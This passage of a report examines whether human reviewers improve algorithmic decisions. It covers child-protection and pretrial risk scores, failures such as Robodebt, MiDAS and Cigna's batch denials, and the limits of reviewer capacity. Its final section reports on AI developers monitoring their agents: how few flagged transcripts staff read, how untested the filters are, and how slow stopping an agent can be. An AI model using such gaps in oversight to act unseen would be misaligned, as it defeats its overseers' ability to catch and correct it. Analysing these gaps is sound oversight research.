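The first row assumes a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a high-risk score and nobody else. Under that rule the county would have investigated many more children than it did, and an agency with a limited number of investigators would probably have set a higher cut-off. Under a stricter rule that selected only the children whose scores triggered the default, the tool would have chosen 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still wider than the workers' gap.

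Interviews and observation suggest that the workers produced racial balance without needing to aim for it. They considered everything they knew about a family and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

The evidence on accuracy is much less stable. In the first analysis, the tool was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the new data, the tool was correct for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. The gap in accuracy between Black and white children did narrow, from 13.6 percentage points for the tool alone to 5.8 for workers using it.

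All these accuracy figures count a decision as right if it matches what happened to the child later, but an investigation can itself lead to a removal or prevent one. The workers were also trying to do something other than predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict. Their overrides clearly changed who got investigated, but it is not known whether they reduced the number of mistakes.

#### What the tool changed

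*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 that staff were free to dismiss. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same risk score, the gap fell from 6.4 points to 3.3.

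Most of this change came from the reports with the highest scores, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. Investigation is the default for most of these reports, so the decisions became more equal where the county had made the tool hardest to override.

Cheng and colleagues found that human reviewers made the tool's decisions more equal. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that people made more equal decisions with the tool than without it. These findings can both be true. In an invented example, suppose a hotline receives 100 reports about Black children and 100 about white children, and 60 of the reports about Black children and 40 of those about white children have high scores.

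| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: all high scores, no low ones | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Workers alone: 70% of high and 40% of low scores for Black children, 55% and 35% for white children | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| Workers with the tool: 75% of high and 30% of low scores for both groups | 57 | 48 | 9 |

The tool treats children with the same score alike, but its decisions reflect the full difference in scores between Black and white children. When workers decide without seeing the scores, their decisions don't closely match them, but they treat Black and white children with the same score differently. Seeing the scores may make workers more consistent without making them follow the scores completely.

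Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly point out that Cheng's comparison is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to work without people. But a county that wants to know what its reviewers add has no other baseline. The comparison Rittenhouse and colleagues use is the right one for a county deciding whether to buy such a tool.

The two teams' figures for the period before the tool also differ. Stapleton and colleagues found that the gap narrowed only from 7.8 to 7.1 points when the tool arrived, while the other team found a fall from 10.9 to 7.6. Stapleton's team counted children, while the other team counted reports and classed a report as Black if any child on it was Black. They also studied different years. The size of the improvement is therefore less certain than the size of the wide gap under the tool alone.

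Researchers using a before-and-after comparison can also mistake another change for the effect of the tool. If the county had started another effort to reduce racial disparities in 2016, the figures would look the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no clear trend in the gap before the tool was introduced. However, the overall gap dropped in 2016 and then grew again over time, and only the improvement among the highest scores lasted.

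Reports of abuse served as a control group for removals from home, because the county always investigates them and the tool therefore couldn't affect them. Relative to those reports, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool under a contract with the county and still work with it.

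This study offers some evidence on accuracy. It counts dismissing a report as a mistake if the child entered foster care within six months, and an investigation as unnecessary if it confirmed none of the allegations. The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all reports that staff were free to dismiss.

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly dismissed, white | 1.50% | 1.17% |
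| Wrongly dismissed, Black | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Unnecessarily investigated, white | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Unnecessarily investigated, Black | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Wrongly dismissed reports and unnecessary investigations both became rarer for Black and white children. The gap between the groups in wrongly dismissed reports stayed at 1.5 points because the rate fell equally for both, while the gap in unnecessary investigations narrowed from 3.1 to 2.4 points. These measures rely on later decisions by caseworkers and courts, who may be biased. They also measure people and the tool together, so they don't show whether decisions to override the score were better than decisions to follow it.

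### Child protection teams in the western United States

A randomised trial avoids most problems with before-and-after comparisons. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports one that ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random, but the screen showed no score for the others. Each family stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again.

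The score summarised the family's history but not the new allegation, so the teams had important information that the software lacked. They were free to disregard the score, and they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure whether decisions had improved. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by a statistically significant 0.05 standard deviations.

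Teams that saw the score made better choices about which children to investigate, without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than those whom teams without the score decided not to investigate. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score freed staff to think about who was in the household and what had changed recently. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

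This is the best evidence in this field that professionals can use a score without simply obeying it and get better results. But it compares people who had the score with people who didn't. For legal and practical reasons, Grimon and Mills couldn't test the score alone. They estimated from their data that it would probably have done worse than the teams, and that it would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Those estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened to families if the teams had decided differently.

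The results by race are large but uncertain. When teams did not have the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When they had it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more, but not by enough to rule out chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four gaps together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in how their statistical software handled the calculation.

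#### A score that only morning teams could see

Another large county in the western United States introduced a risk score in December 2021, but because of a technical limitation, its system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This created something close to a trial, which Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used to study about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child on one report.

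The study concludes that the risk score had small effects. Staff became less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to send low-risk families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. Decisions about high-risk reports didn't change much, and the effects faded over time. The score predicted removals from home better than the staff's own decisions did, but it left out the current allegation, which the law requires staff to consider.

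The morning and afternoon teams were less alike than they would have been in a real trial. They received somewhat different proportions of reports from law enforcement, medical staff and families. After the county introduced the score, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%. To tell whether seeing the score led to more investigations, the researchers needed to know how the teams had differed before. They describe a method for this in their paper but acknowledge that the time records were too unreliable to apply it. The small effects are therefore only suggestive.

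The study is even less informative about race, because its main models adjust for race instead of estimating separate effects for Black and white children, and race is missing from the records of 44% of the children. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the county could require teams to justify dismissing a high-risk report, a rule similar to the default in Allegheny County. That might give the score more influence, but their data can't show whether it would make decisions more equal.

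Recordings from a different Colorado county help explain why scores can have so little effect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, where some teams had access to a score. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely ignored those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they attributed the difference to the software putting too much weight on the past or lacking context.

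The researchers found only two cases in which staff changed a decision because of a high score. The staff weren't hostile to the software, and some of their objections were reasonable, since it hadn't taken the new allegation into account. But staff could raise the same objection to any inconvenient score. The transcripts show how staff justified departing from the score, not whether they were right to.

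### Judges and risk scores before trial

American judges use risk scores to decide whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions. A score estimates, for example, how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) describes research that compared judges' decisions with a score's predictions and suggested that following the predictions could reduce crime, jail populations and racial inequality together.

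Results from courts that adopted the scores have been less encouraging. The same paper cites studies in which, when judges departed from a tool's recommendation, they more often favoured white defendants and treated Black and Latino defendants more harshly. Eiermann and colleagues list Megan Stevenson's 2018 study among those in which algorithmic tools had uneven, surprisingly modest or statistically insignificant effects.

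Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky makes both of the comparisons that the Allegheny studies make separately. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, judges disagreed with the recommendations for certain types of defendants, which made them more likely to require bail from Black defendants. Racial disparities were larger than before judges had the tool, and larger than they would have been if judges had followed its recommendations.

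Human review made the system more equal in Allegheny County but seems to have made it less equal in Kentucky. This may be because the reviewers were correcting different things. Allegheny's staff thought the tool relied too heavily on certain records, and adjusting for that happened to help Black families. A judge who thinks a score is too lenient towards a particular defendant may be reacting to a real danger or to a stereotype. Working conditions may matter too. Child protection staff in Allegheny County pass their recommendations to a supervisor, and Grimon and Mills found that the score they studied improved equality more in larger teams. But no study has tested these explanations by moving the same tool from one setting to the other.

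The Kentucky comparison also has weaknesses. Other things in the courts may have changed when judges received the scores. Judges also know facts about a case that the score leaves out, so a difference in how often they override it for Black and white defendants isn't necessarily discrimination. For example, if the police files describe more serious threats in one group's cases, a fair judge would override the score more often for that group.

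Accuracy is hard to measure here because, as with refused loans, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. The disparities therefore show that overrides changed the totals unequally, but not how many overrides were wrong.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports early results from a trial in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score, in only some cases, chosen at random. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences.

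The score may have widened an existing difference in how the judge treated men and women. With the score, the judge seemed more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men whom the score rated as risky. The paper calls this evidence suggestive, and the data were preliminary. The trial again compared decisions the judge made with and without the score, so it can show that the score didn't make the judge's treatment of Black and white defendants noticeably more or less equal, but not whether the judge improved on the score.

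The paper also gives a reason to doubt that following the score more closely would improve decisions. Its analysis suggests that the recommendations may be harsher than necessary unless a court considers missed hearings and new crimes sufficiently harmful. A judge who releases someone against such a recommendation could be correcting the tool, even if the decision makes the judge look less consistent with its predictions.

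*Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial in Utah that may be better at separating good reasons for overriding the score from bad ones. Judges there made their first decision after an arrest using only computer files, again with the score in some cases and without it in others. The files contained the charges, the police's sworn account of why they made the arrest, and whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up. The researchers obtained the same material, so in principle they can check whether a fact that seems to justify overriding the score for a Black defendant also led judges to override it for white defendants.

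## Cases in which review was missing or nominal

The recruiters, hotline staff and judges in those studies all looked at their cases. In several well-known failures, nobody looked at the cases, or somebody signed off without looking. Unless a competent reviewer with the file, enough time and the authority to decide would have reached a different result, these failures don't prove that a human should have checked each decision, though people often cite them as proof. If the rule itself was wrong, a diligent reviewer might have applied it just as the software did.

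### No review: Uber's driver accounts

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts with no person involved. A driver can't take rides through a deactivated account, so the income from Uber stopped at once. The case concerns events between 2018 and 2022. It began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, as the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains. (The EDPB is the board that brings together the EU's national data protection authorities.)

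Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that drivers temporarily lost access when Uber's system flagged them for suspected fraud, such as taking a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low.

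Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had discontinued the policies years ago. The Dutch authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB reported in October 2026 that no court had yet made a final decision.

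The size of the fine is a poor guide to how many drivers were affected. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, under a legal maximum of 4%, and that the authority has not published the number of drivers affected. Uber's figure of 126 is incomplete because it covers one year and excludes suspected fraud.

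CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the authority's main finding as the "complete absence of human intervention". That is enough for a breach because EU law largely forbids decisions with such serious effects unless a person is meaningfully involved. The authority didn't need to establish how many suspensions were mistaken, and the published summaries give no error rate.

A reviewer could probably have caught some mistaken findings of fraud. A driver may have taken a detour because a road was closed, or a trip may never have started because the passenger didn't turn up, and the driver could explain either in a minute. Uber could still argue for suspending an account before checking if it suspects that the driver is cheating passengers that evening, but then a person has to check within hours, because the driver loses money until someone does.

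If passengers give worse ratings to drivers with a foreign accent, however, each driver's file shows only a low average. As with the southern loan applicants, Uber would have had to compare whole groups of drivers to find the bias.

### Review removed: Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency removed most of the human review from its checks for overpayments. For years it had compared the income that people on benefits reported with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files where an overpayment looked most likely, and a compliance officer checked each one.

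The scheme that became known as Robodebt started with pilots in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. Recipients became responsible for explaining any difference between the two records. If a difference remained unexplained, the agency calculated a debt from averaged tax data, according to Services Australia, as the agency is now called.

In an invented example of averaging, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, A$26,000 in all. She then stops work, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. The agency divides A$26,000 by 26 and attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight. She therefore appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits, and she receives a demand for money she doesn't owe.

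The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that income averaging assumes steady earnings all year. Steady earnings are unlikely for people without regular full-time work, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and unlawful. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called it "patently unreliable".

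When Australia's Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid a further A$112 million, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A debt calculated by averaging could be roughly right for someone with steady wages but still had no legal basis, so an error rate would make little sense here.

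A reviewer who checked the student's payslips would easily have caught the error in that file. Appeals provide direct evidence of this, because they were heard by a tribunal whose members had the time and authority that reviewers usually lack. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, but the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision cancelled one person's debt while leaving the method in place for everyone else.

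Staff involvement alone did not prevent the problem either. The scheme's early versions included a manual process in which staff handled the cases, but staff could also fall back on averaging, and would do so if instructed to.

The more important check came before launch, when competent officials reviewed the rule and spotted its flaw. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an account in a law society journal, reports that officials in the social services department warned throughout January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned a possible need to change the law on averaging, and agreed that officials should develop the proposal. The version that later went to cabinet didn't disclose that the agency would use averaging, the method the officials had questioned, to decide what people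 were entitled to, and the commission found it misleading.

The commission also criticised the software's rigidity. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes its finding that the system could do nothing outside its coded rules, which would stay in place until people changed them. Most software has this limitation, but it did damage here because the agency had no working process for changing the rules when it lost an appeal.

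### Review removed: MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers'. Until August 2015, the system could issue a finding of fraud without a staff member making the decision. Claimants found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

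In later lawsuits, claimants alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them had stopped using, gave them ten days to answer and treated silence as fraud. They also alleged that it spread a quarter's wages evenly across the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt but on a smaller scale.

The error rates come from the agency itself. It first reviewed 22,427 automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In 2017 it published results for a larger set, which it divided by whether staff had played any part:

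| Who made the finding of fraud | Findings reviewed | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

"Wrong" means that the person hadn't committed fraud. Some of them may still have received too much money by mistake.

Few scandals allow such a comparison. Findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those without it, which favours review. But cases were not assigned at random, so staff may have received those with better evidence. An error rate of 44% is also terrible for accusations of dishonesty. Almost 10,000 people were falsely accused even though an employee had taken some part in the finding.

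MiDAS is nevertheless the case in which the lack of review explains the most about what went wrong. Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch between two databases nor an unanswered message establishes it. A competent official who had to cite evidence that someone had lied would have found none in most of these files, and would have had good legal grounds to refuse to find fraud. The legal definition of fraud would have helped a reviewer in Michigan, whereas the instruction to average made review ineffective in Robodebt.

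Michigan law now requires an employee to examine the facts and independently find intent before the Unemployment Insurance Agency accuses a claimant of fraud. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations, and the state settled the case for $20 million.

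### Review in name only: Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, began using a model in 2013 to score applications for their risk of error or fraud. An employee reviewed those with the highest scores. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, this employee received no information about why a score was high. An official who knows only that an application scored high can't check whether the score is justified, and has some reason to keep looking until they find a problem.

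One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other uses of nationality data.

The model was only one part of the scandal. A fraud team also investigated all the customers of certain childminding agencies as a group, and officials stopped payments to parents because of the agency they had used. Under the harshest rule, the tax authority reclaimed a whole year's benefits from parents who could not prove they had paid their full contribution. For example, a parent who received €9,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove she had paid only €900, had to repay the whole €9,000 (invented figures).

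In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published its report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). The committee found that officials had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also blamed the legislators who wrote the rules and the administrative courts that upheld them. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

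A better reviewer would have helped only some of the families in this case. An official with time could have phoned a parent about a missing signature. But once the €100 was missing, a conscientious official who followed the case law would still have demanded €9,000, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The judges who reviewed these decisions had both time and authority, and they confirmed the error until October 2019, when the court held that the law allowed for proportionality.

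The discrimination was hard to see by reading individual files, as biased ratings at Uber would have been. The tax authority looked for missing signatures more often among people without Dutch nationality, but an official would have needed the scores of the families whose files nobody opened to notice this.

### Review in name only: Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna had a doctor sign its denials. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes the company's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), which checks whether Cigna's policy covers the test or treatment for the diagnosis on a claim. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial.

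According to company documents seen by the journalists, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. One of the patients, himself a physician, saw his doctor about persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it wasn't medically necessary.

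Cigna contests this account. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its position, the company calls the claim about 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It says that PxDx speeds up approvals and that the company's doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant policy before they sign. It also says the doctors would reverse a denial on appeal if someone showed them that the test was necessary. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

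No court has decided who is right. Six patients sued in California, in a case that began in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) narrowed the case considerably:

- **Three plaintiffs had the wrong system.** A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that these three patients had no such letter. They offered no evidence against this, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not handled their claims.
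- **The plaintiffs can't recover the benefits themselves on the present complaint.** According to Courthouse News, they hadn't identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to payment.
- **The claims about the process can go ahead.** The judge found it adequately alleged that Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans, which promise a medical director's decision, if in practice an algorithm decides and the director merely "pushes the button". A claim under California's unfair competition law also survived.

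The judge had to take the patients' allegations as true when ruling on the surviving claims, so the ruling does not establish whether they are. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, which leaves two. In it, both sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask in late October for permission to represent other patients, and that arguments on that request run until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

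A careful doctor might have decided differently after seeing the patient's record, which would have mentioned the bone pain. A doctor who saw only the two codes and the coverage policy would have had nothing to add, even with an hour for each claim. More time does not help a reviewer who has the same data as the software, as the Swiss experiment on maths rankings also suggested.

It is also unclear how many of the denials were wrong. Cigna's lawyers often quote a line from the investigation itself, which says in effect that PxDx was a cheap way to find claims the company was entitled to refuse. If that is true of most of the 300,000, proper review would have led to mostly the same refusals at greater expense. The patients would still have a serious grievance, because they were promised a doctor's judgement and didn't get it. Finding out how much harm the fast reviews caused would require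 independent doctors to read the full records for a sample of the denials. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the lawsuit, but no such sample is public.

### Why scandals are a biased sample

All five cases became known because something went badly wrong. When an officer notices that a debt belongs to the previous tenant, the file is corrected without a parliamentary inquiry. Case reports therefore can't show how often review works, or whether failures are rarer in organisations that have it. To find out, we would need to know how many systems run with and without effective reviewers and how many of each kind fail, but nobody records this. The reports also leave out software that makes harmless decisions well without any review.

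The failures that come to light are also atypical. A human rights organisation supported the French drivers, and Sterling reports that a digital-rights group helped them obtain data about the decisions. Robodebt sent similar demands to hundreds of thousands of people, who could compare them. A lender whose model misreads one kind of foreign payslip may refuse forty people a year, who are unlikely to learn of one another.

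Hindsight is also a problem, because inquiries reconstruct what a reviewer could have known, which is usually more than a reviewer with a full queue would have noticed. The error in the student's debt is obvious to anyone who has read the royal commission's report, but an officer in 2016 would have seen one discrepancy among thousands, many of them real overpayments, with an official-looking calculation on the screen.

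## How many outputs people can check

A careful officer with thousands of files in the queue still has only so many hours. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses this limit as a capacity condition. An organisation can review everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs in a period, L is the reviewer time that one proper check takes, and C is the reviewer time available.

Suppose an online marketplace uses software to decide which sellers' listings to block (an invented example, like all the marketplace figures below). The software makes 20,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes 3 minutes, so checking them all would take 1,000 hours a day. If each reviewer has 6 useful hours a day, the marketplace would need 167 reviewers. It has 20, who have 120 hours between them. They can spend 21.6 seconds on every decision, or check 12% of them properly and leave the other 17,600 unchecked.

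A reviewer with 21.6 seconds can read the listing's title and the software's reason for blocking it, but probably not the seller's reply. Journalists reported that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, an eighteenth of that time, but Cigna disputes the figure.

Which option corrects more mistakes depends on how many a quick look can catch. Suppose the software makes 1,000 mistakes a day, an error rate of 5%, and a proper check catches 40% of mistakes but wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions. Reviewers who properly check a random 12% of decisions correct 48 mistakes and introduce about 23, a net gain of 25. Reviewers who glance at every decision introduce 190 mistakes at the same 1% rate, so they have to catch 21.5% of the software's mistakes to do equally well. If haste doubles their wrong overrides to 2%, they have to catch 40.5%, slightly more than the 40% that a proper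 check catches.

Three minutes is too low an estimate if it covers only the reading. *Flow-by-Flow* divides the time per item into identifying the kind of statement, judging it, and acting on the judgement. If each override takes another 15 minutes to write reasons and restore the listing, the average rises to 3.4 minutes per decision, and the team gets through about 2,090 decisions a day instead of 2,400.

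Overload is also hard to see from inside the organisation, because when rushed reviewers catch fewer mistakes, a manager who counts overrides would conclude that the software had improved. If reviewers go from catching 40% of 1,000 mistakes to catching 10%, overrides fall from 400 to 100, even though the software makes just as many mistakes.

### When volume keeps growing

The obvious remedy is to hire more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow*, which appeared in August 2026, proves that hiring only delays overload if the work grows at a compound rate and capacity grows by a fixed amount each year. Let g be the yearly growth rate of the work, s the ratio of capacity to work at the start, and a the yearly hiring as a share of the original team. The work exceeds capacity after t years, where

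t = (ln s + ln(1 + a × t)) / ln(1 + g)

Both hiring terms are inside logarithms, so each additional year of relief requires more hiring than the last. The growth rate is in the denominator, so lowering it has a larger effect in the long run. The table applies the formula to a company whose team could handle twice its present volume.

| Policy | Years until the work exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| 30% growth, no hiring | 2.6 |
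| 30% growth, team doubled once | 5.3 |
| 30% growth, hiring 20% of the original team every year | 5.5 |
| Growth halved to 15%, no hiring | 5.0 |
| Growth halved again to 7.5%, no hiring | 9.6 |

For the first few years, hiring works about as well as slowing growth, but hiring again helps less than slowing growth again. A second doubling of the team, to four times its original size, delays overload by another 2.6 years, while a second halving of growth delays it by another 4.6. Even a permanent 95% cut in the work postpones overload by only 11.4 years if the remaining work still grows by 30% a year.

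The proof is correct but relies on strong assumptions. If the team can also grow at a compound rate at least as high as that of the work, it never becomes overloaded. The paper limits its argument to fields such as patent examination and court filings, where anyone can submit material, errors do severe harm, no mechanical test can establish whether an output is correct, and people remain accountable for mistakes. It excludes a hospital whose fixed staff uses AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its own caseload.

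The model's growth rates also haven't been fitted to a real institution. The paper cites a surge at the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, but one month doesn't establish a compound growth rate. A lender's volume also can't grow by 30% a year forever, because only so many people want a loan, although applicants with AI assistants could each apply to fifty lenders.

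### Less time and rarer errors

Reviewers who are short of time usually check each item less carefully rather than check fewer items. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. After those promotions, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners have more experience, which should improve their work, so this result is fairly strong evidence that time matters. It isn't conclusive, because a promotion can also change other parts of the job.

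Overload can also cause delay. In a study of more than 200,000 applications to the European Patent Office, also cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, examination took longer when the office's workload was higher at the time of filing. An institution can protect the quality of each check by letting its queue grow, but applicants then wait longer.

Reviewers also do worse when there is little to find. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The volunteers were not trained screeners, and a missed tool had no consequences, so the exact rates may not carry over to a loan officer or a content reviewer.

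The effect could be worst for small groups. Suppose sellers who write in a second language account for 4% of the marketplace's blocked listings, and the software is wrong about 8% of those. A reviewer would see such a mistake only once in about 312 blocked listings, even though the error rate for these sellers is high.

### Where people already read almost nothing

For years, content moderation has involved more decisions than people can check. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed an EU database in which large platforms must record each moderation action, such as removing or hiding a post. In the first 100 days from September 2023, the eight largest social media platforms reported 353 million actions, or about 3.5 million a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 29,000 hours a day, the work of almost 5,000 reviewers. The database also excludes posts that a platform's software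 examined and left alone, so checking every entry would not reveal posts that the software should have acted on but didn't.

AI developers now have the same problem with their own agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company, which makes the Claude models, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for human input accounts for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions.

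Anthropic therefore has software monitor the agents. The software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Staff read about 50 a week, according to the company's risk report of August 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) brings these figures together. People thus read about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The two figures come from separate reports, and the calculation covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

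Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own account that between one and ten in every 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

These shares alone don't show that oversight is failing, because most transcripts presumably contain nothing that needs attention, and few involve a decision about a member of the public. The important number is how many serious problems the software discards before a person sees them, and there is little evidence on that. At Anthropic, automated filters and AI-written summaries reduce the flags to the 50 that people read, and the company wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries or the human review.

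A small team that keeps up in an ordinary week can also fall behind in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years, though Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could speed up in a crisis. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene as one way multi-agent systems can fail.

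Stopping a system can take longer than reading its output. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started to review the flag three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours.

### Sending people to the riskiest outputs

An organisation that can't check every decision can check the most harmful ones first. Suppose 1,000 of the marketplace's 20,000 daily decisions suspend a seller's whole account, and the rest concern single listings. Properly checking every suspension takes 50 hours, which leaves 70 hours, enough to check 1,400 of the listing decisions, or about 7% of them. The marketplace could choose the ones with the lowest confidence scores, as in selective deferral, provided the software doesn't assign high confidence to wrong decisions about one group.

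How a marketplace measures harm affects which sellers' listings people review. If it prioritizes listings by price, reviewers will mostly see those of well-off sellers, though a blocked €60 sale may matter more to a seller who needs the money for rent.

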